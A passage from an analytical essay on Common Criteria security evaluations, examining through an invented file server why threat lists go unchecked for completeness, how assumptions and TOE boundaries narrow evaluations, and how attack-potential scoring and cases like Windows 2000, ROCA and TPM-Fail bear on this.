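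In the last row, no threats are left, and the laboratory would be evaluating a file server whose only claimed security feature is logging what administrators do.

Nobody at the company considered that an attacker could replace one of the server's software updates with a version that copies every file to his own machine. This would make O1, O2 and O3 largely pointless, because the attacker's software would be running on the server and could read the files as the server does. The document still contains six entries and six objectives. The evaluator finds their links and justifications in order and gives the same verdict as before, because no work unit in ASE_SPD.1, ASE_OBJ.2 or ASE_REQ.2 includes a question about updates.

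If someone at the company thought of the tampered update and listed it as T5, the Security Target would fail until the company also added an objective, a justification and at least one requirement, which the evaluators would then test. Leaving T5 out has no consequences at this stage. A developer who writes a longer and more honest list therefore takes on more work and more risk of failure than one who writes a short list.

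### Why a deletion cannot cause a fail

The file server's result holds generally. Let *D* be the set of threats, policies and assumptions in a Security Target, *O* its objectives and *R* its functional requirements. Leaving aside matters of form, a pass under ASE_OBJ.2 and ASE_REQ.2 means that these conditions are true:

1. Every objective in *O* traces to at least one entry in *D*.
2. For every entry in *D*, at least one objective traces to it, and the objectives that do so are together sufficient.
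3. Every objective contributes to each entry it traces to.
4. For every product objective in *O*, at least one requirement in *R* traces to it. These requirements are together sufficient, and each contributes.
5. For every requirement in *R*, its dependencies are also in *R*, or the developer has justified their absence.
6. No requirements in *R* conflict.

Suppose we delete a threat *t* from *D*, along with the objectives that traced only to *t* and the requirements that served only those objectives. The claim is that if the original document passed, the shorter one passes too.

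An objective that survives the deletion traced to some entry other than *t*, so it still has a link and condition 1 holds. Condition 2 holds because each remaining entry keeps all its objectives, so if they were sufficient before, they still are. Condition 3 holds because all the remaining links were in the original document. Likewise, condition 4 holds because each surviving objective keeps all its requirements. Condition 6 holds because removing requirements cannot create a conflict between those that remain.

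Deleting T3 could violate condition 5 if the requirement for network encryption depends on a requirement for key generation that the company had traced only to O3. If the company deleted key generation along with T3, network encryption would have an unmet dependency, and the evaluator could object. But key generation also contributes to O1, so the company should keep it and trace it to O1.

A company that deletes a threat from its Security Target must still keep at least one product objective and one requirement, or the evaluation would run into problems elsewhere. It must also revise passages that mention the threat, such as an explanation of its assurance requirements that refers to thieves. A Security Target that claims strict conformance to a Protection Profile must include the profile's threats, so the company cannot delete one of those without breaking the claim. In that case the result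 applies to the profile instead, because evaluators use matching work units for profiles and the profile could have omitted the same threat.

Each condition covers only the entries, objectives or requirements that the developer has put in the document. Completeness would require a condition covering every threat that matters in the intended use, and neither component contains one. The stated aim of ASE_OBJ.2 is to determine whether the objectives "adequately and completely" address the problem definition, but a shorter definition is easier to address completely.

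An evaluator can still notice a missing threat or mention it to the company. But a pass under these two components is not evidence that the threat list is complete, because a trimmed list passes whenever the full one does.

### What an objective that traces to nothing reveals

There is one place in these checks where an evaluator might conclude that a threat is missing. When an objective traces to nothing, Common Criteria gives three possible explanations:

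- the rationale is incomplete, so the developer forgot to write down a link;
- the objective has no useful purpose;
- "the security problem definition is incomplete".

The third matters here. If the company deletes T3 but keeps O3, the evaluator sees that the server must encrypt its disks but finds no stated reason, and can easily guess that the company left out a threat of theft. The evaluator can raise this in an observation report, and the company may put T3 back.

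An unlinked objective can also help improve a list of threats that was incomplete from the start. Suppose the company had written an objective O5, "the product keeps earlier versions of files that users cannot alter", without linking it to anything. When asked why, the company might realize that earlier versions protect against ransomware and add the attacker to its list. The evaluator would then have to examine whether O5 is sufficient against that attacker, and might find that it is not, for example because the product keeps earlier versions for only a day.

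However, the company does not have to add a threat. The document also passes if the company deletes O5, or if it adds a policy that "the server must keep earlier versions of files", which avoids mentioning ransomware. The company can also try to trace O5 to an existing threat. That should not work for T2, because keeping old versions does not stop one user from reading another's files, and the necessity test exists to catch such links. The policy is harder to object to, because a policy can restate the objective.

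The bigger limitation is that the clue appears only if the developer has already declared a countermeasure. The actual file server has no objective about ransomware or software updates, so there is no untraced objective to prompt the evaluator to ask about those threats. Buyers would most want to know about these omissions, because the product may have no protection against the missing threats at all. The clue is also absent when the product has a protection but the developer never wrote an objective for it.

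The clue is weaker still in direct-rationale documents. Under ASE_OBJ.1-2, an objective for the environment that traces to nothing still points to a possibly incomplete problem definition. But these documents contain requirements for the product and no objectives for it, and ASE_REQ.1-15 gives different explanations for a requirement's failure to trace. It lists an incomplete rationale, requirements with no useful purpose, and incomplete objectives for the product, which is odd because the product has none. It does not list an incomplete problem definition. An evaluator who found a disk encryption requirement with no threat behind it could still suspect that a threat of theft was missing, but the methodology would not prompt them to.

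## Whether evaluators question the assumptions

A developer can leave out a threat without mentioning it, as the file-server company did with the tampered update, or exclude it more openly with an assumption. Under A2, the file server's administrators are competent and not hostile, so the evaluation does not cover an administrator who copies the finance director's files and sells them. The company only had to word A2 clearly and add OE2, the matching objective for the customer. It did not have to argue that hostile administrators are rare or that its customers screen their staff.

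The company had four ways of dealing with this administrator, whom the earlier example listed as threat T4:

| What the company does | What it writes | What the evaluator judges |
|---|---|---|
| Counters him with the product | T4, an objective and a requirement, such as encryption of each user's files | Whether the encryption is sufficient, and later whether it works |
| Counters him with the environment | T4 and OE2 | Whether careful hiring diminishes the threat enough |
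| Assumes him away | A2 and OE2 | Whether A2 is clear and OE2 would uphold it |
| Leaves him out | Nothing | Nothing |

If the company listed T4 and traced it to OE2, it would have to explain why hiring rules stop a thief. If it relies on A2 instead, a one-line justification is enough. The buyer is still better off than if the company had left the administrator out, because anyone who reads A2 learns that the certificate offers no assurance against him.

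Adding an assumption is as safe for the developer as deleting a threat. The developer also adds an objective for the environment that upholds the assumption almost by definition, and the conditions on functional requirements apply only to the product's objectives. The document could still fail if the assumption is vague, obviously contradicts another entry, or removes something that a Protection Profile expects the product to do.

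### Two statements in one note

According to a note in clause 7.1.4 of Common Criteria Part 1, assumptions are "considered to be true" during an evaluation and "not tested in any way". But the note also states that evaluations of Security Targets and Protection Profiles "help detect unrealistic assumptions for the type of TOE and operational environment", and that these "can become unacceptable".

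The two statements are compatible if testing an assumption differs from judging whether it is realistic. An evaluator does not visit customers to find out whether A1 is true, but may know that small firms rarely have a locked server room. However, the note contains no instruction to act on that knowledge, because ISO's drafting rules keep requirements out of notes. The phrase "can become unacceptable" also does not specify who would reject the assumption or on what grounds. An evaluator who finds A1 unrealistic therefore needs a work unit under which to fail it.

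The two work units in the Common Criteria (2022) methodology that most obviously apply to assumptions do little to make evaluators question them. ASE_SPD.1-4 covers only whether the assumptions are clear, and ASE_OBJ.2-6 covers only whether the environment would uphold an assumption if it achieved the relevant objectives. If the company replaced A1 with "soldiers guard the server in an underground vault" and added an objective that the customer provides the vault and the soldiers, both work units would be satisfied.

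ASE_CCL.1-17 allows an evaluator to reject some assumptions, but only when the Security Target claims conformance to a Protection Profile or a package of requirements. The evaluator rejects an assumption because it conflicts with the profile, and would do so even if every customer met it.

Evaluators also look at the product's manuals. If the Security Target includes the standard's requirements for guidance documents, the manuals must fully reflect the objectives for the environment. The evaluator can therefore insist that the company tell customers to lock the server room. This instruction makes an unrealistic assumption harder to overlook, but doesn't remove it.

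The best basis for an objection is probably the introduction to the Security Target, where the developer states the product type. The April 2017 edition of Common Criteria Part 1 gave examples of product types that can mislead consumers, including a PC operating system that is secure only if the PC has no network connection, floppy drive or CD/DVD player, and a firewall that is secure only if everyone who can connect through it is benign. These products depend on conditions that a buyer would not expect from their type, which is close to the wording of the 7.1.4 note. An evaluator could object that the introduction is misleading, but the developer could probably answer by disclosing the condition there and keeping the assumption.

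Evaluators do have to follow up assumptions in one special case, when a developer builds a product from components that laboratories have already evaluated. The evaluator then determines whether the Security Target for the combined product upholds each component's assumptions, either by repeating them or by turning them into requirements for the combined product. If an integrator combined the file server with a directory service, for example, the assumption that "the directory identifies users correctly" could become a claim for the laboratory to test, because the directory would now be part of the product and the evaluator could examine it.

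### Moving functions into the environment

The company cannot assume that its own encryption works, because assumptions may concern only the environment. However, the developer decides where the TOE ends and the environment begins, so it can make assumptions about a part of its own product if it places that part outside the TOE. Common Criteria's examples include assumptions about the "non-TOE part of the product", such as the hardware in the device that will contain the TOE.

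Suppose the company moves the line as follows:

- users log in through the customer's directory service;
- the operating system encrypts network traffic;
- the disks encrypt themselves;
- a separate log server records what administrators do.

Each of these is a normal design choice. T1, T2, T3 and P1 are still in the Security Target, and each still has an objective. But the objectives for T1, T3 and P1 now belong to the environment, and the laboratory tests only O2 (access control). Even O2 depends on the directory service to identify each user correctly. The buyer sees the same threats and may not notice how much less the laboratory examined.

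The standard sometimes requires evaluators to take a component on trust. If the laboratory cannot evaluate a third-party component because evidence about it is unavailable, the component belongs in the environment, and the Security Target must include an objective that it works as intended. A supplier can therefore cause this by refusing to disclose how its component works. Another laboratory may have evaluated the component separately, but that is outside the scope of this evaluation.

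The Swedish scheme has a narrower rule for cryptography. *Scheme Note 18* (2024), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security (CSEC), lets a developer place the implementation of basic cryptographic operations in the environment and still claim the matching requirements. This helps when the source code is unavailable, since evaluators need the code for everything in the TOE at EAL4 and above. CSEC expects the change to have little effect on the evaluation. Developers cannot move cryptographic protocols that the product uses and claims into the environment, and the Security Target must clearly state what is there.

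Patel (2026), in *SoK*, sorted recurring failures in Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes. Class E1 covers badly drawn boundaries. If the boundary is too broad, the laboratory waits for evidence that the developer cannot supply. If it is too narrow, the certificate excludes parts that customers rely on. A developer can also transfer security functions to the environment one at a time. Each transfer may be reasonable, but "enough of them hollow the evaluation out". Patel blames marketing pressure and consultants who look for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate.

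Two published Security Targets show the TOE boundary changing during evaluation. The revision history of a 2015 Security Target from the Canadian scheme includes the entry "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs" (observation reports). Red Hat removed requirements from its 2009 Security Target for JBoss Enterprise Application Platform 4.3.0 in one revision and added components to the TOE in a later one.

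The Canadian entry is the better evidence that someone checks these boundaries, because certifiers' objections brought more of the product into the evaluation. But they may have objected because the old boundary was unclear or inconsistent with the rest of the document, not because they doubted an assumption.

Patel's account is limited evidence. Patel worked as an evaluator at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, mainly on cryptographic testing, and makes no claim about how common each failure is. The US scheme also requires exact conformance to a Protection Profile, so developers there have little freedom to choose their own assumptions. For class E1, Patel relies mostly on public records, including these two documents from other schemes.

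The taxonomy's advice could also worsen the problem of hollow evaluations. Patel recommends that developers find someone to supply evidence for every component inside the boundary, or move the boundary. This would prevent many delays, but moving the boundary would also put poorly documented components in the environment, where evaluators assume they work.

### What schemes add

Schemes can require more than the methodology does. CSEC's scheme note, for example, requires the security problem to be "well-defined, non-trivial" and not misleading given the product's type and description. The version of the file server whose only threat was a colleague opening a file by mistake would probably fail in Sweden. A Security Target that assumed all of a file server's users were honest might also fail, since buyers would expect the product to keep users out of each other's files.

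CSEC also requires the description of threats and attackers to show how each attacker can interact with the product and which assets are exposed. The company would probably have to explain how the outsider in T1 reaches the network. CSEC presents these rules as clarifications of the Common Criteria rather than additions, which supports reading the 7.1.4 note as a real power to refuse assumptions. But CSEC's note doesn't define "non-trivial" or "misleading", which leaves much to the certifier's judgment.

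A certifier can also object before the evaluation begins. Under CSEC's *Scheme Note 27* (2018), a certifier briefly reviews the Security Target when the company applies and may put the application on hold. The note's example reasons for a hold are internal contradictions, conflicts with the standard, an unclear scope and ambiguous terms, but not unrealistic assumptions. The list is not exhaustive, and the Security Target must also comply with Scheme Note 18, so a misleading problem definition could presumably be grounds for a hold.

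It is hard to know how often evaluators object to an assumption. CSEC keeps the outcome of its review internal, apart from a brief statement to the sponsor or evaluator if the document falls short. According to Patel, schemes publish the Security Target and a certification report but not the evaluation technical report. If an evaluator persuaded a developer to drop an assumption, the public might see only a line in the revision history, or nothing. The lack of well-known refusals is therefore weak evidence that evaluators never object.

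The US scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), has a rule that limits evaluations that leave out a product's main functions. atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* explains that, since February 2025, Protection Profiles must include the product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". If the company marketed its server as a way to share files securely, a profile that covered only its logs would not be acceptable. However, the rule concerns what the product does, so a profile could include all the core functions and still assume that nobody hostile will use them.

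### Windows 2000 and its assumed users

Microsoft's Windows 2000 is the best-known example of a product whose certificate depended on a doubtful assumption about users. It received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 after evaluation against the US National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). The profile was based on the C2 class of a Defense Department standard from December 1985.

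The profile assumed that users were non-hostile and well managed, and covered only inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. In the file-server example, the assumption about users would be like extending A2 from the administrators to everyone with an account. It may have suited a government office with vetted staff and its own closed network, but not a general-purpose operating system that many customers would connect to the Internet.

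Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist who worked on the secure operating system EROS, criticised the certificate soon after it came out. In a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002), he agreed with another member that the profile specifies a product's functions, while the EAL specifies only the level of assurance. In a longer essay, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, he argued that the profile's requirements were not enough to protect a computer connected to the Internet. Strangers on the Internet do not belong to a well-managed community of users, so they fall outside what the laboratory evaluated.

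Neither the laboratory nor the scheme was well placed to object to the assumption. The laboratory was evaluating Windows against a profile that already contained the assumption. Evaluators at the time used the older methodology, which checked internal consistency separately, but a profile that assumes friendly users and only casual threats is consistent. The scheme belonged to the same government that had written the profile.

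Microsoft also had good reasons to use the profile. From January 2000, US policy required products that handled national security information to be evaluated, and the government supplied profiles for developers to use. This left buyers to notice that the assumption did not fit their situation.

Jarvis (2004) replied to Shapiro in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, writing on a personal blog and not for the scheme. Jarvis agreed that the profile was not enough for Internet-connected systems, "but who said they were? No one." Jarvis argued that buyers should read the Security Target to check that it includes the functions they need, and that the Common Criteria is not at fault if they compare products only by EAL.

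This is a fair defence of the evaluators, who never claimed that Windows 2000 was safe from hostile users, but a less convincing defence of the certification system, because it depends on buyers understanding the documents. Jarvis himself gave the Controlled Access profile as an example of one that consumers may not understand. Trade press coverage could also mislead buyers. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) compared certification to the Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval, although it added that a certificate does not show that a product will meet the buyer's needs.

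Shapiro and Jarvis also disagreed about EAL4. Shapiro claimed that evaluators inspected essentially none of the code, and Jarvis correctly pointed out that the methodology required them to examine a sample. The dispute has little bearing on the assumption, though. If evaluators had read every line of Windows, buyers could have been more confident that it met the profile, but the profile would still have assumed that users were not hostile.

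The profile remained in use despite the criticism. In December 2005, TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* reported that Microsoft's latest certified products had again been evaluated against it, and argued that the choice of profile mattered more than the EAL. Microsoft's *Common Criteria Certification*, a list of certified Windows products from the same month, gave their assurance level as "EAL 4 + Augmented".

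## Whether attack testing finds threats the list left out

The checks described so far only involve reading the company's documents, but the laboratory also attacks the product, and an attacker doesn't need a threat list. If the evaluators broke into the file server by a route nobody at the company had considered, the gap in the list might do little harm.

Attack testing comes under the vulnerability analysis requirements, AVA_VAN. The evaluator looks for potential weaknesses in the product, estimates how hard each would be to exploit, and tries the feasible attacks in penetration tests.

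### Five levels of vulnerability analysis

A developer chooses one of five AVA_VAN levels, usually as part of an assurance package. For example, EAL2 and EAL3 include AVA_VAN.2, and EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3.

| Level | Where the evaluator looks for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Public sources, the Security Target, the manuals and the design documents | Basic |
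| AVA_VAN.3 | The same, plus a selection of the source code, concentrating on areas of concern | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | The same kinds of evidence, all of it, by a method planned in advance | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | As for AVA_VAN.4 | High |

At AVA_VAN.1, the evaluator searches places like mailing lists and security forums for weaknesses others have reported. At the first two levels, the search concentrates on the product itself, and evaluators are not expected to know particular conference papers or university theses. From AVA_VAN.3 on, they are expected to know them, and the search widens to the technologies used in the product. For the file server, that would include the encryption methods and network protocols it shares with other products.

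From AVA_VAN.2, evaluators also study the design and guess where it might be weak. They should consider five general kinds of attack:

- bypassing a protection;
- tampering with it;
- attacking it directly, for instance by guessing passwords;
- monitoring the product for leaks, such as how long a calculation takes;
- taking advantage of misuse, for instance when unclear manuals lead customers to set the product up insecurely.

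The scheme's authority can add weaknesses typical of the product type to those the evaluator considers. These prompts matter for completeness because they do not come from the developer. An evaluator thinking about tampering might well ask what happens if someone replaces the server's software, even though the developer never listed that threat.

AVA_VAN.3 adds a focused search, in which evaluators follow up anything that worried them in earlier work but is not a known weakness, such as an unnecessarily complex interface. These are called areas of concern. At the top two levels, evaluators must describe their method in advance, should agree on it with the authority, and may not skip any of the design evidence.

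### How evaluators score an attack

The labels from Basic to High refer to *attack potential*, a measure of the effort an attack takes. The evaluator adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and exploit it | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month. Each further month adds 3 points until the fourth (13) and then 2 until the sixth (17). Anything longer scores 19 |
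| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

An attack that scores 0 to 9 is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more beyond High. The product fails if an attack succeeds and its score is in or below the band the product must resist.

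A Common Criteria example uses a pass number of four to six digits. Users may not repeat a digit or choose a run such as 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. In the worst case the user chooses four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after removing the 14 runs. An attacker would need about 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks for an hour after six failures, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker who stops after five guesses and waits for the reset can make 60 guesses an hour and needs about 42 hours.

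That takes less than a week, which scores 1 point. The other factors score 0 because the attacker can be a layman with no inside knowledge or special equipment, and nobody controls access to the terminals. The total is 1, and the product fails at every level. The text describes this score as below Basic, but the Basic band in its table starts at 0, so the example may be left over from an older table.

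Suppose an evaluator finds that a malformed request to the file server lets one user read another's files. The attack took an expert three weeks, using public manuals, an ordinary account and a normal laptop. It scores 4 for time and 6 for expertise, and the total of 10 is rated Enhanced-Basic. The server would fail at EAL4 but pass at EAL2.

These scores are approximate. According to the methodology, the point values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies, and an authority can require a different approach. The evaluator also has to allow for weaknesses that are harmless separately but make each other easier to exploit. Under the methodology, motivation is part of attack potential but has no points of its own.

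The developer's list of threats also affects the level the product must meet. The methodology suggests that the author score every attack "the author has in mind" that must not succeed, then choose a level that covers the highest score. An attack the author did not think of therefore cannot raise the level.

### Missing routes and missing harms

The methodology doesn't restrict the evaluator's choice of attack method or how the attacker interacts with the product, and "if an attack is possible, then it is to be considered". However, a potential vulnerability is defined as a weakness that someone can use to violate the security functional requirements, so the developer's requirements limit which results count as a successful attack.

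The company never thought of the tampered update, in which an attacker installs his own version of the software and can then read everyone's files. This defeats FDP_ACC.1, the access control requirement the company did claim, so an evaluator can pursue the attack even though no listed threat involves updates. The company might reply that its download site belongs to the environment, or that a server running different software is no longer the evaluated product. The evaluator might not win this argument, but has grounds to raise the issue.

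A ransomware attacker, by contrast, could steal an employee's password, log in and encrypt every file that the employee is allowed to edit. However easy this attack is, it violates none of the server's requirements, because the server still encrypts its traffic and disks, controls access and logs what administrators do.

Attack testing can therefore make up for a threat list that omits a route to a harm the requirements cover, but not for one that omits the harm itself. This also applies to threats that the company deletes on purpose. If it removes T3 (the stolen disk) together with the objective and requirement for disk encryption, an evaluator who takes out a disk and reads it has not found a vulnerability in the standard's sense.

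### Other limits on the search

The operational environment also narrows the search. An evaluator can set aside a weakness if measures in the environment would prevent its use. The methodology's example is restricting physical access to authorized users. Under A1, the file server is in a locked room, so the evaluator could set aside an attack through a service port on the back of the machine. Evaluators should also set up their tests to meet the relevant objectives for the environment, which means they attack the server as the company assumes customers will run it. The results will not show what would happen to a server kept under a desk.

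Weaknesses in parts of the product outside the TOE do not count either, although Common Criteria warns against misrepresenting the evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole product. If the file server relies on the customer's directory service for logins, a flaw in that service is not a flaw in the TOE, even if it lets a stranger read every file.

A third limit is the claimed attack potential. Evaluators do not have to test for attacks above the level that the product must resist. If they find one, they report it as a *residual* vulnerability, which does not affect the verdict.

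Vulnerability analysis also excludes attacks that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm, because the standard's assurance requirements do not cover them. Evaluators check that the product implements the algorithm correctly in other parts of the evaluation, through design review and testing.

Finally, the search depends on what people already know. In class E7 of the taxonomy, which covers vulnerability analysis, Patel points out that evaluators cannot find weaknesses published after their search, or look up the history of a software library they do not know the product contains. "There is no work unit for finding an unknown flaw", so the depth of the analysis depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, and on commercial pressures.

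Schemes and the 2022 edition have partly addressed the first two problems. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), the evaluator should repeat the search of public vulnerability databases if at least 30 days have passed by the time the scheme finishes its comments on the final report. CC:2022 also requires a list of third-party components from AVA_VAN.2 upwards, including those delivered with the TOE but not part of it. The list should help with forgotten libraries, but AVA_VAN.1 does not require it, and the November 2022 methodology for AVA_VAN.2 has no work unit that explains what to do with it.

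### What happens to a weakness that violates no requirement

Suppose the evaluators of the file server, working at AVA_VAN.2, find four weaknesses. They would have to treat them quite differently:

| Weakness | Requirement violated | Verdict | What the evaluator reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A layman can read another user's files within a day | Access control | Fail | An exploitable vulnerability, in the technical report and an observation report |
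| An expert can do the same in three weeks | Access control | Pass | A residual vulnerability, in the technical report |
| Someone in the server room can read files through a service port | Access control | Pass, because of the locked room | The reason for excluding it |
| An intruder with a stolen password can encrypt the files that its owner may edit | None | Pass | Nothing, unless the evaluator chooses to |

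The methodology requires the evaluator to report every exploitable and residual vulnerability, with its source, a description, the score and the requirement the product does not meet. The ransomware attack does not correspond to any unmet requirement, and no work unit requires the evaluator to record it another way.

The evaluator still has two ways to mention it. The evaluation technical report ends with recommendations, which "may include shortcomings of the IT product discovered during the evaluation". The evaluator could also write an observation report asking the authority to clarify, for instance, whether a file server's Security Target can leave out the destruction of files. Observation reports are required only after a fail verdict.

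Both documents go to the evaluation authority. Each scheme decides whether the developer or sponsor may see them, and the laboratory may have to remove sensitive material first.

If the authority learns of the ransomware attack, it could press the company to add a threat, especially in a scheme that forbids misleading problem definitions. The company might also fix the problem voluntarily. But the evaluator has to pass the product, because the overall verdict depends on whether the product meets its Security Target.

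An evaluator must therefore report a flaw that only an expert could exploit, after weeks of work, but need not report a more urgent attack that anyone with a stolen password could carry out the same day.

### Four failures of evaluated products

Researchers have repeatedly broken products that had passed an evaluation. A break can have several causes:

- the threat was missing from the list (a failure of completeness);
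- the threat was on the list, and the evaluators missed the attack (a failure of analysis);
- the attack was harder than the level that the product claimed to resist;
- the Security Target left the weak part to the environment.

Patel mentions four well-known examples, which mainly illustrate how little assurance vulnerability analysis provides. The threat list in each product's Security Target would show which cause applies. The classification below is based on each product's purpose instead, so a particular Security Target could change it.

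Shops use PIN-entry devices to read a customer's card and PIN. Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson, security researchers at the University of Cambridge, showed that an attacker could wiretap one with a paperclip. Patel, who describes the device as certified, says the attack involved cutting a small hole in the case and hooking the paperclip onto an internal communication line.

Such a device is meant to protect card transactions from people who may handle it, so a thief who tampers with the case is the most obvious threat to list. This was probably a failure of analysis. Patel's explanation is that nobody had thought of such a cheap attack.

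The scoring table supports this. Suppose a proficient person spent three weeks taking apart a few terminals and then needed brief access to one in a shop. The score would be 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, which is Basic, so the device should have failed at any level. If the attack needed an expert instead, the score would be 11, and the device could have passed at AVA_VAN.2.

The evaluators could also have set the attack aside if the Security Target assumed that shopkeepers guard their terminals. Even with the right threat on the list, the requirements could have been at fault if they protected the PIN in the keypad and processor but not on the line that the paperclip touched.

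ROCA, a flaw published in 2017, affected Infineon chips that generate RSA keys, which are used for encryption and digital signatures. The chips chose their prime numbers in such a regular way that an attacker could work out some private keys from the public ones. They held certificates at high assurance levels, and Patel notes that the chips' analysis had claimed resistance to High attack potential.

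The threats to a chip that makes and stores private keys surely include an attacker who wants the private key, so the list is unlikely to be at fault. The evaluators missed the ROCA flaw, but it is less clear that they broke any rule. RSA itself is sound, so ROCA is not strictly a weakness in an algorithm, and ordinary tests of the implementation would not reveal it because a weak key still encrypts and decrypts correctly. An evaluator could reasonably have thought that the problem fell outside both algorithm assessment and implementation testing.

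The score also depends on when the evaluator calculates it, because the time counted includes both finding the weakness and developing the attack. If ROCA took experts more than six months to discover, it would score 19 + 6 = 25, beyond High, and the chip would pass even at AVA_VAN.5. After publication, a proficient person might need a month and a few hundred networked computers, which count as specialised equipment. The score would then be 4 + 3 + 4 = 11, and the same chip would fail from AVA_VAN.3 upwards. By this calculation, the original verdict could have been correct under the rules even though the chip was insecure.

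TPM-Fail and Minerva are timing attacks published in 2019. TPM-Fail affected security chips in computers (trusted platform modules), and Minerva affected smart cards and some cryptographic software. Making a digital signature uses a secret number, and in the affected products the signing time revealed information about that number. An attacker who timed enough signatures could work out the signing key.

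Protecting that key is one of the main reasons to have such a chip, so the threat was very likely on the list here too. The kind of attack was also familiar, since timing attacks on cryptography had been public knowledge since the 1990s. The 2022 methodology lists timing as a source of leaks under "monitoring" and notes that a remote attacker can collect it over a network, though evaluators of these products worked from earlier texts. These two look like the clearest failures of analysis, unless the Security Targets excluded the affected signing function or claimed resistance only to weaker attackers.

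All four examples therefore look more like attacks that testing missed than threats that the list left out. But they are a poor sample for judging how often threat lists are incomplete. They are famous because researchers defeated the main protection that the product was sold to provide, and developers rarely forget to list the threats it addresses. If ransomware destroyed the files on the invented server, nobody would report that an attacker had broken a certified product, because no certified function would have failed. Windows 2000 is a better example of an incomplete threat list, because its profile assumed friendly users.

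### What studies of certified products measure

According to Patel, some researchers mine the public collection of certificates and match published vulnerabilities to certified products on a large scale. Their studies can show how many certified products have known vulnerabilities, including ones disclosed after certification. Patel makes no claims about frequency and leaves that question to those researchers.

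The matching does not usually reveal why the evaluation failed to prevent the problem. A vulnerability report identifies the affected product and describes the flaw. It does not normally mention whether the flaw was in the evaluated part of the product or which requirement it violated. A researcher would have to read each Security Target to find out, and ask a series of questions about each vulnerability:

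1. Was the flaw in the TOE, in the evaluated version and configuration?
2. Did it violate one of the functional requirements?
3. Could an attacker exploit it if the environment met its objectives?
4. Was the attack within the claimed attack potential when the evaluation took place?

If every answer is yes, the evaluators missed something they should have found. If the answer to the second question is no, the list may be incomplete, or the developer may have left the threat out for a good reason, such as a separate product that deals with it. Someone would still have to decide whether the threat mattered in the intended use, which automated matching cannot easily do.

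The public documents may not be enough to answer the fourth question. An evaluator may have found the weakness, scored it above the claimed level and reported it as residual, but that report goes to the authority, not the public. Outside readers therefore can't tell whether the evaluator found the weakness and correctly set it aside or never noticed it.

Vulnerability databases are also more likely to record a flaw in a product than the absence of a protection it was never meant to have. The file server's lack of any defence against a stolen password and ransomware might not get an entry. Even if every vulnerability were matched to the correct certificate, the results would therefore probably undercount the threats that were left out.

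## Who decides which threats belong on the list

A Security Target's author, often the developer, chooses which threats to list, and neither the document checks nor attack testing adds any that are missing. But a developer who claims conformance to a Protection Profile adopts a threat list that other people wrote, and the profile determines how much of it the developer may change.

### Who writes Protection Profiles

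According to Common Criteria, three kinds of sponsor typically pay for a profile: a community of technical users who want to agree on requirements for a type of product, one or more developers who want a minimum baseline, and a government or large corporation that specifies what it is willing to buy. A regulator can also allow only products that meet a profile.

These sponsors know different things about threats. A government department that buys firewalls for its own offices knows its buildings, its staff and some of its enemies. Firewall developers know how their products fail, but they have an interest in a baseline that all their products can meet. The technical community for network devices includes developers, government agencies, laboratories and universities, which should help. The standard does not require such a mix, because the process of deriving a problem definition is outside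 its scope for profiles as well. Each group decides whom to consult and whether to ask the public for comments.

Authors also have a reason to keep the list short. Common Criteria does not allow partial conformance to a profile, so it makes the author responsible for ensuring that the profile is not "overly onerous". Each extra threat for the product to counter brings requirements that every conforming product must meet. If half the file servers on the market have no protection against ransomware, they cannot conform to a profile that lists it as a threat for the product to counter.

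Authors can soften this by attaching a threat to an optional requirement. Some optional requirements are the developer's choice, while others become compulsory if the product has the relevant function. For example, a profile for file servers could list ransomware as a threat tied to an optional requirement to keep earlier versions of files. Two products could then conform to the same profile with different threat lists, and a buyer would have to compare their Security Targets to notice.

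### Three kinds of conformance

Each profile states how closely a Security Target must follow it. Under *exact* conformance, the Security Target has the same threats, policies and assumptions as the profile, apart from optional ones. *Strict* conformance lets the developer add threats and policies but not remove any. Under *demonstrable* conformance, the developer may also word the problem differently, but must argue that the new version is equivalent to the profile's or more restrictive.

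Suppose a profile for file servers had the same six entries as the company's Security Target (T1 to T3, P1, A1 and A2). The table shows what the company could do with its Security Target.

| What the company wants to do | Exact | Strict | Demonstrable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete T3, the stolen disk | No | No | Only if other entries cover the same events |
| Add T5, the tampered update | Only if the profile offers it as an option | Yes | Yes |
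| Replace T1 with a policy | No | No | Yes, if the policy covers the same events |
| Drop A1, the locked room, because the server has a tamper-proof case | Only if another profile claimed alongside supplies the objective for the case | Yes | Yes |
| Add an assumption | No | Only if it takes over nothing that the profile expects the product to do | As for strict |

All three types of conformance stop the company from quietly deleting T3 and its countermeasures, which it could do freely in a Security Target of its own. Exact conformance also stops the company from adding a threat. If it thinks of the tampered update after the profile is finished, it can still protect its product, but it cannot list the threat or have the laboratory evaluate the protection as a separate claim. It would have to persuade the profile's authors to revise it.

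Exact conformance is meant for Protection Profile authors who do not want Security Targets to contain threats or requirements they have not considered. It also makes products easier to compare, since every developer claims the same things. However, one group's judgement of completeness then applies to every product of that type until the profile's next version.

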